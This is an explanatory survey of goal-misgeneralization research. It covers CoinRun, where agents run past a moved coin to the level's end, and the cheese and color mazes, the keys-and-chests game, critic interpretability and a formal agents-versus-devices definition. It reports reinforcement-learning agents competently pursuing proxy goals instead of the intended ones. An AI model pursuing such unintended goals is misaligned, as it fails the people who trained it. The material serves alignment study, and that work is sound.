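Agents need to train on many levels before they generalize to new ones. CoinRun, the first of the Procgen games, appeared a year before the full suite, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues. They trained nine agents, eight of them on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and the ninth on an unlimited supply. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Across the whole Procgen suite, agents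 needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

CoinRun is a platform game seen from the side. The player starts at the far left, jumps over chasms, dodges saws and pacing enemies, and wins by collecting a coin. The level generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the positions of the crates, and the types and positions of the obstacles. It always puts the coin at the far right. An agent therefore needs general running and jumping skills to do well, but in every training level, reaching the coin is the same as reaching the right-hand end.

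Another Procgen measurement suggests how easily an agent could learn to follow the second description. To find the score trivially achievable in each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the screen. In CoinRun, this policy scored 5 points out of a possible 10. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores, so the policy must have finished about half of its levels, presumably by running to the right and jumping. An agent can therefore earn half the available reward without learning to recognize the coin or any other object.

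### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the 2021 paper, gives the fullest account of the experiment. The team trained its agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, far more levels than earlier agents had needed. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The network received one small image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. The agent earned a reward of 10 for collecting the coin, which ended the episode, and earned nothing for anything else. One training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so other groups could repeat it without large computing resources.

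For the test, the team changed only the position of the coin, placing it at random somewhere the agent could reach. The agent had never seen such a level. It still jumped the chasms and avoided the enemies, but it generally went past the coin to the right-hand end. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

In slides for the 2022 conference, Langosco and colleagues compared this with a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the images the agent received. Shah, summarizing the work for his newsletter, singled out CoinRun as a particularly clear example of capabilities carrying over when the objective did not.

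The reward was correct throughout. The agent received it only for reaching the coin, and would have received it wherever the coin was placed. Researchers also did not have to look for a search process inside the network, because they could predict the agent's path through new levels by assuming that it went to the right-hand end, but not by assuming that it went to the coin.

### How many coins an indifferent agent collects

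An agent that heads for the far end of the level rather than the coin still collects many coins, because the coin is often on its route, so its raw success rate can look respectable. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reran the experiment as the starting point for their own training method. Their standard agent, trained on the same number of levels and for the same number of steps as in the original experiment, collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels.

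They compared this with a crude policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right, which collected the coin 55.50 percent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. They also watched the trained agent reach the right-hand wall in one level and jump up and down there indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

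Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would hit the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. This is a better baseline than a crude policy that dies more often, because it separates response to the coin from skill at the game. The agent that had trained only with coins at the right-hand end missed the moved coin slightly less often than this baseline. It may therefore have been responding to the coin a little, which would make "ignores the coin" a small exaggeration. But an agent that pursued coins would have beaten the baseline easily.

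### Randomizing 2 percent of the levels

The team then trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of each agent's training levels. They recorded a failure of capability when an agent died or got stuck on a level like those used in training, and a failure of the objective when it reached the end of a test level without getting the coin.

Randomizing 2 percent of the levels, or 2,000 in a training set of 100,000, produced a large improvement. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read the graph as showing that this cut objective failures to about a third. Further randomization helped more.

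A rough calculation shows how small an incentive this was. Suppose a policy that just heads right collects a randomly placed coin 55.5 percent of the time, as in the later rerun. If 2 percent of the levels have such coins, the share of the available reward that it loses is about

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.555) \approx 0.009$$

or less than 1 percent. Training picked up on this difference and produced agents that went for the coin much more often. Learning to pursue the coin was evidently within the network's reach, and the original training set had given it no reason to do so.

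The result is less encouraging as a remedy. The randomized training levels were of the same kind as the test levels, so the agents no longer faced something entirely new. The team could also vary position because it knew that position was the proxy. A designer who has not noticed a proxy would not know which levels to change.

The graph also showed that failures of capability became more frequent as the share of randomized levels rose, which the 2021 post did not explain. The commenter guessed that a few moved coins are enough to teach an agent that it must do something more complicated than run right, but not enough to make it good at that. An agent that turns aside for coins also has to attempt jumps that a right-running agent can skip. If the guess is correct, the original agent performed well partly because its goal was easier.

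### The wall and the critic

Saying that the agent goes to the right-hand end is still ambiguous. Every CoinRun level ends in a tall wall, so the agent might have learned to move right or to seek out tall walls that face left. Both would produce the same behavior on ordinary test levels, just as seeking the coin and going to the end produced the same behavior on ordinary training levels.

Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop when it got there, while one just heading right should keep going. The agent walked through the wall in all 114 cases.

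In 2021 the team plotted the critic's estimate of the value of the current situation over a single run on a level with a moved coin. The estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than in response to the coin. The team also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The wall stood out, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did too. The team concluded that the maps showed the wall mattered more than the coin but could not rule out that the coin mattered too. The 2022 paper tested this more thoroughly, with value estimates for 950 images. The coin barely affected the estimates, which were highest at the wall, although the actor walked straight through it.

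This is possible because the actor chooses actions without consulting the critic. The critic's estimates matter only in training, where the simplest version of the method scores an action by

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate before the action, $V(s_{t+1})$ is its estimate afterward, and $r_t$ is any reward received in between. If the result is positive, training makes the action more likely.

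The two parts have to produce different kinds of output, which probably explains why they settled on different proxies. The critic must produce a number. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in $k$ steps is worth

$$10 \times 0.999^k$$

which comes to 9.9 at 10 steps and 8.2 at 200. To get this right, the critic needs something in the image that indicates how close the end is, and a tall wall coming into view is an excellent sign. The actor only has to produce an action. Almost anywhere in any training level, a good action involves moving right, however far away the end may be. The 2021 post described "move right" as a proxy that is simple in terms of actions, although no simple feature of the image corresponds to it. The critic does not output actions, so it could not use that shortcut.

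Both proxies worked perfectly in training, so nothing pushed the actor and critic toward agreement, even though they share a visual network. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find an agent's goal by looking inside it. The critic is an obvious place to look because it explicitly estimates how good each situation is. A researcher who examined it would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have predicted its behavior wrongly as soon as the wall became permeable.

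### An agent that seemed to value coins

The year before, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had trained a CoinRun agent for around 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about 1 level in 200 (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020). They worked out which objects in the image raised or lowered the critic's estimate.

Their method, called integrated gradients, starts by splitting the network in two. One part, $A$, turns the image $x$ into the activity of a middle layer, and the other, $F$, turns that activity into the value estimate. The method raises the layer's activity gradually from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each component contributes to the change in the estimate:

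$$\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha \; \odot \; A(x)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the estimate for this image and the estimate for a layer with no activity. A second technique grouped them into a few recurring patterns, several of which matched objects in the game. One pattern responded to saws, others to moving enemies, and another to coins. Coins usually raised the estimate and hazards usually lowered it, as one would expect of an agent pursuing the coin. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin.

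Koch and Langosco's team ran this published model on levels with moved coins. It behaved like their own agent, going to the right-hand end and collecting the coin only if it ran into it on the way. They also applied the interpretability tools to these new levels, where the coin generally no longer made a positive contribution to the critic's estimate. A single pattern had picked out coins on ordinary levels, but on the new levels coins appeared in several patterns, mixed with saws or patches of colored ground. The team called these interpretability results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to coins in some way, but how it detected them seemed to depend on their surroundings.

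*Understanding RL Vision* already contained the likely explanation. It warned that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, so the critic can divide the credit between them in many ways. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percent when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 percent for the coin and 1 percent for the wall, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall, with a similar effect. A large contribution from the coin on ordinary levels is therefore weak evidence of how the estimate would change if the coin appeared alone. Even the background shape that the network misidentified as a coin was next to a wall.

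Hilton and colleagues had tested some of their findings by editing the network. When they removed the pattern for saws, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, which is good evidence that it used that pattern to avoid saws. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins. Editing out the coin pattern would have been informative, because an agent that heads right should be able to finish ordinary levels without recognizing coins.

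Jacob Hilton replied to the 2021 post with several cautions about the comparison. The published model had trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed as two gray squares in the top left corner of the screen. The team had tested it on the Procgen version, which leaves the squares out, so the test moved the coin and removed the speed information at the same time. The second change was not trivial, since Cobbe and colleagues had reported that the game is much harder without that information. Hilton noted that his group had released models and tools for both versions, which would allow a cleaner test.

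Hilton also questioned the team's use of the new levels both to choose which patterns to display and to measure their contributions. The coin pattern might still have contributed, but too weakly to be selected. Choosing the patterns on ordinary levels first would show whether this had happened. If the pattern's contribution had shrunk, the early layers might be responding less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might be giving the same response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both. The tools also illustrate each pattern with the images that trigger it most strongly, so a pattern that gives coins only a little weight could still be illustrated with images of coins.

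These points weaken the team's conclusions about how the network handles coins, but they matter much less for conclusions about its behavior. Hilton himself had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. The team's own agent, trained on the Procgen version, did the same even though no squares were missing.

### DeepMind's replication

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment in 2022 with a different setup. They used another actor-critic algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, so the agent could in principle keep track of a coin that had gone off the screen. They trained agents from 10 random starting points on almost 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many as in the original experiment, and evaluated each agent on 1,000 episodes.

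The agents still learned to go to the end of the level. When the coin was in the middle, they typically ignored it and scored poorly. The group then made the coin invisible, and the agents earned almost exactly the same reward as before. These agents seem to lack even the slight sensitivity to the coin that Langosco and colleagues had measured.

More varied training data is the usual answer to poor generalization, but a thousandfold increase in the number of levels made no difference to the goal the agent learned, because every added level had its coin in the usual place.

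Varying the coin's position helped, and again a little variation was enough. When the DeepMind group trained agents with coins 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along the level, the agents went on to collect coins anywhere in it. The 2021 team had placed a few coins all over the level, while the DeepMind group moved coins often but never far from the end. Both approaches made running to the wall a worse strategy than collecting the coin, and in both cases the agents pursued the coin in most or all of the new positions. Other games needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in a maze, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the reward moved around within quite a large region.

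## 2021: the maze and the keys-and-chests experiments

In CoinRun, the proxy was a direction, because moving right always led to the coin. Koch and Langosco's team also trained agents in three other games adapted from Procgen, each with a different kind of proxy. The proxy was a location in one maze game and a visual feature of the goal object in another. In the keys-and-chests game, it was a subgoal the agent needed to earn its reward. The team grouped direction and location as action-space proxies, because an agent can follow either with a simple rule about where to move. They classed the visual feature as a case of ambiguous observations and the subgoal as an instrumental goal.

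### Cheese in the corner

Two of these games began as proposals on the Alignment Forum in 2019. Evan Hubinger wanted a definitive demonstration of a system whose capabilities generalize but whose objective does not. He suggested training an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marked the end, then testing it on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, go to the end as intended, or navigate skillfully to the arrow. One reader couldn't tell whether the arrow or the end was the intended goal in the larger maze.

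Hubinger guessed that agents would favor proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to specify in terms of their observations. He also thought the network would have to be able to learn an internal search. Shah, who had sketched a similar experiment, did not think search was necessary. But he was more pessimistic about whether an agent's skill would carry over to new mazes, and expected one trained on small mazes to fail completely on larger ones.

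Hubinger worried about demonstrating something trivial, because if experimenters deliberately make two goals coincide throughout training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent learns the wrong one. He thought that observation captured a good part of the problem, but he hoped for a more natural environment with many possible proxies.

The team built a simple version and reversed the roles of object and place. The agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the upper right corner of a randomly generated maze. When the team put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. It navigated unfamiliar mazes using a network with no memory and no component designed for search. The team had changed only the position of the cheese, so the result doesn't settle Shah's doubt about larger mazes.

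Hubinger's guess about simple observations implied that the agent would learn to seek the cheese, because the cheese is a distinctive object in the image. Koch and colleagues suggested that it learned to go to the corner instead because that goal is simple in terms of actions. A commenter on their post pointed out that getting to the corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right. The agent has to find a route whether it seeks the corner or the cheese, so aiming for the corner only saves it the work of locating the cheese. The commenter wondered whether a wrong goal that saves less work would be easier to correct, with fewer well-chosen training examples.

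A follow-up in the 2022 version of the paper suggests otherwise. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the upper right, which they widened from 1 tile across to 15. Once the region is larger than one tile, going to the corner no longer guarantees the reward, and an agent that recognizes cheese has an advantage. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, whereas a little variation had been enough in CoinRun.

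Heading for the upper right remained useful even when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around that corner. The largest mazes fill a grid of 25 by 25 tiles, so a 5-by-5 region covers 4 percent of the grid and a 15-by-15 region covers 36 percent. An agent can head for the upper right for most of its journey and look for cheese only when it gets there. This training teaches the agent to respond to nearby cheese but gives it little reason to turn back for cheese at the other end of the maze.

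### Color against shape

For the second maze, the team placed the goal object at random from the start, which removed location as a proxy. In the 2021 version, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem, then faced a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the yellow star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. In the 2022 version, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 trials.

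This choice is harder to call a mistake than the agent's behavior in CoinRun. The coin was still present in CoinRun's test levels, so the agent was plainly missing what it had been trained to get. In the second maze, the training object was gone, and the training reward had not determined whether yellowness or shape mattered. The agent's choice would have suited someone who wanted yellow things, so Koch and colleagues called it undesirable only if the agent was meant to collect gems.

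A designer usually has an answer in mind, even if the training data doesn't contain it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car trained where school buses are yellow and then used where they are red. Anyone would want the car to identify a school bus by what makes it a school bus. The maze shows that when training leaves such a question open, the learning method's inductive bias determines the answer.

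Ramanauskas and Şimşek also traced the apparent preference for color to the way the game shrinks its images. It draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then reduces it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. This made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20 percent of the time, so in many of the original tests the gem may have been the only object the agent could see.

The researchers rebuilt the game with small mazes, pure colors and objects that stayed visible, and their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line.

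The explanation lies in how computers store color. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. On a plain black background, which the researchers used in later tests, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
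| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can detect the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and which one it learns to use is arbitrary. An agent that uses only the green channel can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for color over shape. The same agent can detect both a green line and a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the green line over the yellow gem were of this kind, which would mean they had learned something about shape.

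The researchers tested this by offering agents a red line and a green line. About half preferred each, and agents that favored green also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship accounted for 56 percent of the variation between agents, so the choice of channel explains much of it but not all. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it relied more on shape than on color.

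These results make the second maze a weaker example of a wrong goal than it first appeared. An agent that can't see the red line has a perceptual limitation, which is closer to a failure of capability. But it still navigates well to the wrong object, and someone who only watched it move could not tell whether its perception or its goal was at fault.

Maze agents do not always favor color. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, and found that shape generally influenced their later choices more than color did. Image size may explain some of the difference. Their agents saw 8-by-8 mazes at 128 by 128 pixels, so each tile was 16 pixels wide. In the largest mazes of the original experiment, tiles were less than 3 pixels wide, which left little room to show a shape.

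Brown and Young also asked whether choices that training never settled follow any pattern. They offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, including some with colors and shapes that no agent had trained on. They then tried to summarize each agent's choices by giving every object a single score, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

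Under this formula, no set of scores could describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73 percent of those pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training.

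Those preferences depended on the agent's training history. Most of the agents were trained on one goal and then on another, and they continued to favor features of the first goal even when the second goal did not share them. Retraining an agent on a better goal may therefore not remove the preferences it learned from the old one.

### Keys and chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019, shortly before he argued that a system can fail in this way without any internal search. An agent moves around a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and any key can open any chest. Opening a chest uses up both the key and the chest. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. Barnett suggested training the agent with many chests and few keys, then testing it with many keys and few chests.

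Barnett expected the agent to learn to collect as many keys as possible. With chests everywhere in training, it would nearly always run into one on the way to the next key, so it would not need to look for them. In the test it would spend all its time collecting keys and earn nothing. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce in the ancestral environment and are now plentiful. A commenter added that some things were abundant then and are scarce now, such as sunlight and time spent with other people. People miss them but put little effort into getting them, much as the agent would neglect chests.

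The change in the value of a key is easy to calculate. Suppose opening a chest is worth 1. Each opening uses one key and one chest, so in a level with K keys and C chests an agent can earn at most

$$\min(K, C)$$

With 3 keys and 6 chests, the agent can open at most 3 chests. Another key would raise the maximum to 4, but another chest would not change it. With 6 keys and 3 chests, the maximum is still 3, but only another chest would raise it to 4.

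An agent gets no reward for picking up a key, but actor-critic training encourages it anyway. Suppose that partway through training, an agent without a key goes on to open a chest half the time, and an agent holding a key does so 90 percent of the time. If the critic has learned this, it values the two situations at 0.5 and 0.9. Using the formula from the CoinRun experiment, with a discount factor of 0.999, the action that picks up a key scores

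$$0 + 0.999 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \approx 0.4$$

This is positive, so training makes the action more likely, much as if the key had given a reward of 0.4. The calculation depends on how plentiful chests are, but the agent may learn to pick up keys regardless of the number of chests. Once training stops, nothing corrects that habit if keys stop being useful.

Koch and colleagues trained their agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those too. The agent earned much less reward than in training, but it did open some chests, so the outcome was milder than Barnett had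 predicted.

The team described the agent's behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The commenter who had questioned the corner explanation suggested another description: the agent collects all the keys, then opens all the chests. On this reading it still pursues chests but does things in an inefficient order, and the cost would be small. Suppose three unneeded keys cost the agent 15 steps each. A chest that it opens 45 steps late is still worth

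$$0.999^{45} \approx 0.96$$

of its original value. If the test levels offered about as much reward as the training levels, a large drop in reward means that the agent was leaving chests unopened.

That favors the team's description, but an agent that insists on collecting every key first would also get stuck at the display, because it could never collect the keys shown there. The commenter rightly asked what the agent did when it avoided this trap. An experimenter could hide the display, let the agent collect the last key and see whether it then goes straight to the chests or wanders. It would also have helped to follow Barnett's original plan and compare the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible.

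Whichever description is right, keys were never a perfect substitute for the reward, unlike the other proxies. An agent that collected keys and avoided chests would have earned nothing in training. The agent learned to seek keys because they were scarce, and it needed only a weak tendency to seek chests to score well.

Hubinger had expected researchers to find proxies that achieve the intended goal as a side effect sooner than proxies that require the agent to plan ahead. A cleaning robot with the first kind might value sweeping for its own sake, which would also clean the room. A robot with the second kind might value having dirt in its dustpan and clean the room to get it. The agents that went right or to the corner have the first kind of proxy. Despite the team's label "instrumental", so does the key-collecting agent, since it can go after keys and open chests along the way.

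### Inside the maze network

Researchers could not tell from behavior alone whether the first maze agent had a single goal. In 2023, Alexander Turner and several collaborators took up this question, using a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region. They were testing shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several goals, each of which becomes active in situations like those where it earned reward. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), a series of forum posts under Turner's username, started with predictions about the results. Turner expected the agent to go to the top right region and look for cheese more strongly once there.

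In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so it did not simply ignore the cheese. Agents from the same series that had trained with the cheese confined to a region only 1 or 2 tiles across did not pursue distant cheese.

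Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict, with 82.4 percent accuracy, whether the agent would go for the cheese. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the top right corner, a short walk from the point where the routes separated, or close to that point in a straight line. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent whose only goal is to reach the cheese quickly, because walls may make a nearby piece a long walk away. But leaving this distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and Mini and colleagues were more cautious about its influence than about that of walking distance.

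They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. At the point where the routes separated, this changed the agent's most likely move in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in different places.

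When the researchers set a single value in one channel to 5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have tracked cheese in other ways that the researchers had not found.

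The group also recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity while the agent was running. The agent mostly stopped seeking cheese. Adding the difference between mazes with and without an open path to the extreme top right drew the agent more strongly toward that corner. The two edits also worked when applied together. However, adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not weaken its tendency to go to the corner.

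Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that its representation of them is redundant and spread out. There is good evidence that several influences affect its behavior, but it is less clear that the 11 channels represent a goal. A reader of the posts asked why the channels should count as a motivation to seek cheese when they might only record where the cheese is. Any agent that responds to cheese needs that information, whatever its goal. The paper's tests fit this reading quite well, since subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture.

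Another objection was that an agent can respond to several features of a maze and still act as if it were maximizing one quantity. Turner's group described a possible agent of this kind, which gains value at every step for being near the top right, gains a fixed amount for touching the cheese, and doesn't account for the game ending when it touches the cheese. They doubted that this description would match the data in detail. They suspected that the agent's priorities change within a single maze, in which case no fixed ranking of outcomes would describe it, but they had not yet shown that they do.

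## 2022: two definitions of goal misgeneralization

In the 2021 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues called their agents' behavior "objective robustness failure", a term from Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), though they said they were not entirely happy with the term. Langosco and colleagues replaced it with "goal misgeneralization" in the revised version, which appeared at ICML in July 2022. They credited the new term to a paper by Shah and others at DeepMind and thanked Shah for proposing it.

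That paper was not yet public, and the reference list gave it as "forthcoming". Shah and colleagues posted it on October 4, 2022, and three days later DeepMind published a summary for general readers, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022). The term was already in use by then. Shah had advised the CoinRun team from early on, which is presumably how the term reached them. In August, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, used it in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), which describes the training of an advanced AI system in three phases and makes "the goal misgeneralization problem" the focus of the last. For a while researchers used both the old and new names. The appendix of the revised ICML paper still labels one kind of behavior "OR failure", for objective robustness.

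Langosco and colleagues said they made the change to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, which means writing a reward that does not capture what the designers want. In machine learning, "objective" usually means the function that training maximizes, so a reader could easily take "objective robustness failure" to mean that this function was at fault, although in CoinRun it was correct.

Older terms such as "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers", both in use by 2018, referred to something inside the network that optimizes. "Goal misgeneralization" does not imply that such an optimizer exists, and it places the problem within generalization, which machine learning researchers already studied. But "goal" is ambiguous, because in reinforcement learning it often means just a state that the agent should reach, such as a square on a grid. Langosco and colleagues noted that they used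 the word more broadly, to mean behavior that optimizes for something.

### Agents and devices

The 2021 experiments used Dennett's intentional stance to decide whether an agent had a goal. David Krueger, who joined the team after the first version came out, proposed a way to quantify this, based on *Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg.

The method compares two explanations of a trajectory, τ, which is a record of where a system went and what it did. One explanation treats the system as an agent, which pursues some reward R. The other treats it as a device, which follows a fixed rule d for reacting to whatever it observes, like a wind-up toy that turns when it bumps into a wall. An observer who knows neither the reward nor the rule has to average over all the candidates:

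$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\, p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$$

The weights η are priors for how plausible each reward or rule is before the observer has seen anything. Each weight is multiplied by the probability that a system with that reward or rule would produce the trajectory. The two sums are called the agent mixture and the device mixture. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues describe the first as the probability of the trajectory if the policy is goal-directed, and the second as its probability if the policy is not.

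Averaging keeps either explanation from being favored too easily. If the rules can be detailed enough, some rule will reproduce any route exactly, but it will be one of an enormous number of rules, so its prior weight will be tiny. A reward such as "reach this square" may be one of only a few hundred candidates, and it predicts the whole route. The agent explanation therefore scores well when a simple goal accounts for a lot of behavior. A bottle cap is classified as a device because it has a behavioral objective only in a trivial sense.

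The probability of a trajectory under a rule is simple to work out, because an experimenter can run the rule and see what happens. For a reward, the observer also has to decide how good the agent is at pursuing it. One popular choice is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) \propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

so that each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Such an agent usually does well but sometimes makes mistakes. Another choice is to train a new agent on R and record how often it produces the trajectory, but that usually takes far too much computing.

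Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that nobody can separate an agent's goal from its skill without making assumptions. This method also needs assumptions, but it states them in the priors and in the model of how agents make mistakes, where others can inspect them.

Under the resulting definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it meets two conditions in the new environment. It earns little of the reward it was trained on, and on average its trajectories satisfy

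$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The observer can then work out which goals the policy is likely to have, by weighting each candidate by how well it predicts the trajectory:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Unlike the informal description, the formal definition does not require that the policy appear to pursue a reward different from the intended one. Suppose an agent heads for the blue door in the maze but is so slow that it usually runs out of time. It meets both formal conditions because it earns little reward and a goal explains its route well, even though that goal is correct. An observer would also have to calculate the likely goals to see that this is a failure of capability.

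### Testing the definition on a grid

Orseau tested the definition in a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares, in which a policy can move up, down, left or right. The test used four kinds of behavior that the researchers had constructed by hand:

- A policy in familiar conditions starts at a random square and takes the shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place.
- A misgeneralizing policy also takes the shortest path to the usual place, although the goal is now somewhere else.
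- A policy whose capabilities fail to generalize has memorized one route from one starting square. It starts somewhere else and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to come across the memorized route, which it then follows to the goal.
- A robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.

Each possible reward gave 1 for reaching one particular square and 0 for everything else, and every accessible square had the same prior weight. A device could observe only whether the square ahead of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and its rule assigned a move to each observation. Under both explanations, the system ignored its goal or rule with probability ε and moved at random, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

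The probabilities of whole trajectories are minute, so Langosco and colleagues give them as negative logarithms, where a smaller number means a better explanation:

| Behavior | As an agent | As a device | Reported probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

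If an observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, and $a$ and $b$ are the figures in the agent and device columns, then

$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a - b}}$$

For the misgeneralizing policy this gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{14.1 - 30}} \approx 0.9999999$$

or odds of about 8 million to 1 in favor of an agent. For the policy that lost its way it gives

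$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{72 - 69}} \approx 0.047$$

The paper's figure is 0.0674. Rounding could explain the gap, because 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers and the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 4. A difference of 2.6 would give the published probability.

The verdict on the lost policy is much closer than the others, and the reason is easy to see. A random choice among four moves has a probability of 1/4, so the negative logarithm for 50 such choices is

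$$50 \times \ln 4 \approx 69$$

which matches the figure in the device column. In effect, the best the device explanation can do is to treat the policy as moving at random. The agent explanation does only slightly worse by treating it as having a goal that it almost always ignores.

The robust policy and the misgeneralizing policy are both correctly classified as agents with near certainty. Only the reward distinguishes them, so the definition needs both conditions.

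This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers built the four behaviors to be clear examples, and one of them was largely random movement. The outcome also depends on what the devices can observe. If a device's rule could respond to the direction of the usual goal square, a table with four entries ("if it is above, go up", and so on) would reproduce the misgeneralizing policy's route. There are only 4⁴ = 256 such tables, fewer than the number of squares an agent might be aiming for, so the device explanation would do about as well as the agent explanation.

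Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is of limited practical use. Choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard, and the sums soon become too large to compute. On this grid there are at most 400 goals of the form "reach this square". If a goal could instead be any set of squares, there would be 2⁴⁰⁰ goals, more than 10¹²⁰. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system of several agents does not fit naturally into either class.

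For these reasons the team did not use the definition to judge the video game results, and never computed the two mixtures for CoinRun or the Procgen mazes. It watched each agent, proposed a goal that would explain its behavior, and considered it enough to show that some plausible proxy existed. The permeable wall in CoinRun was more useful for choosing between two proxies than the formula would have been.

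### When to expect the failure

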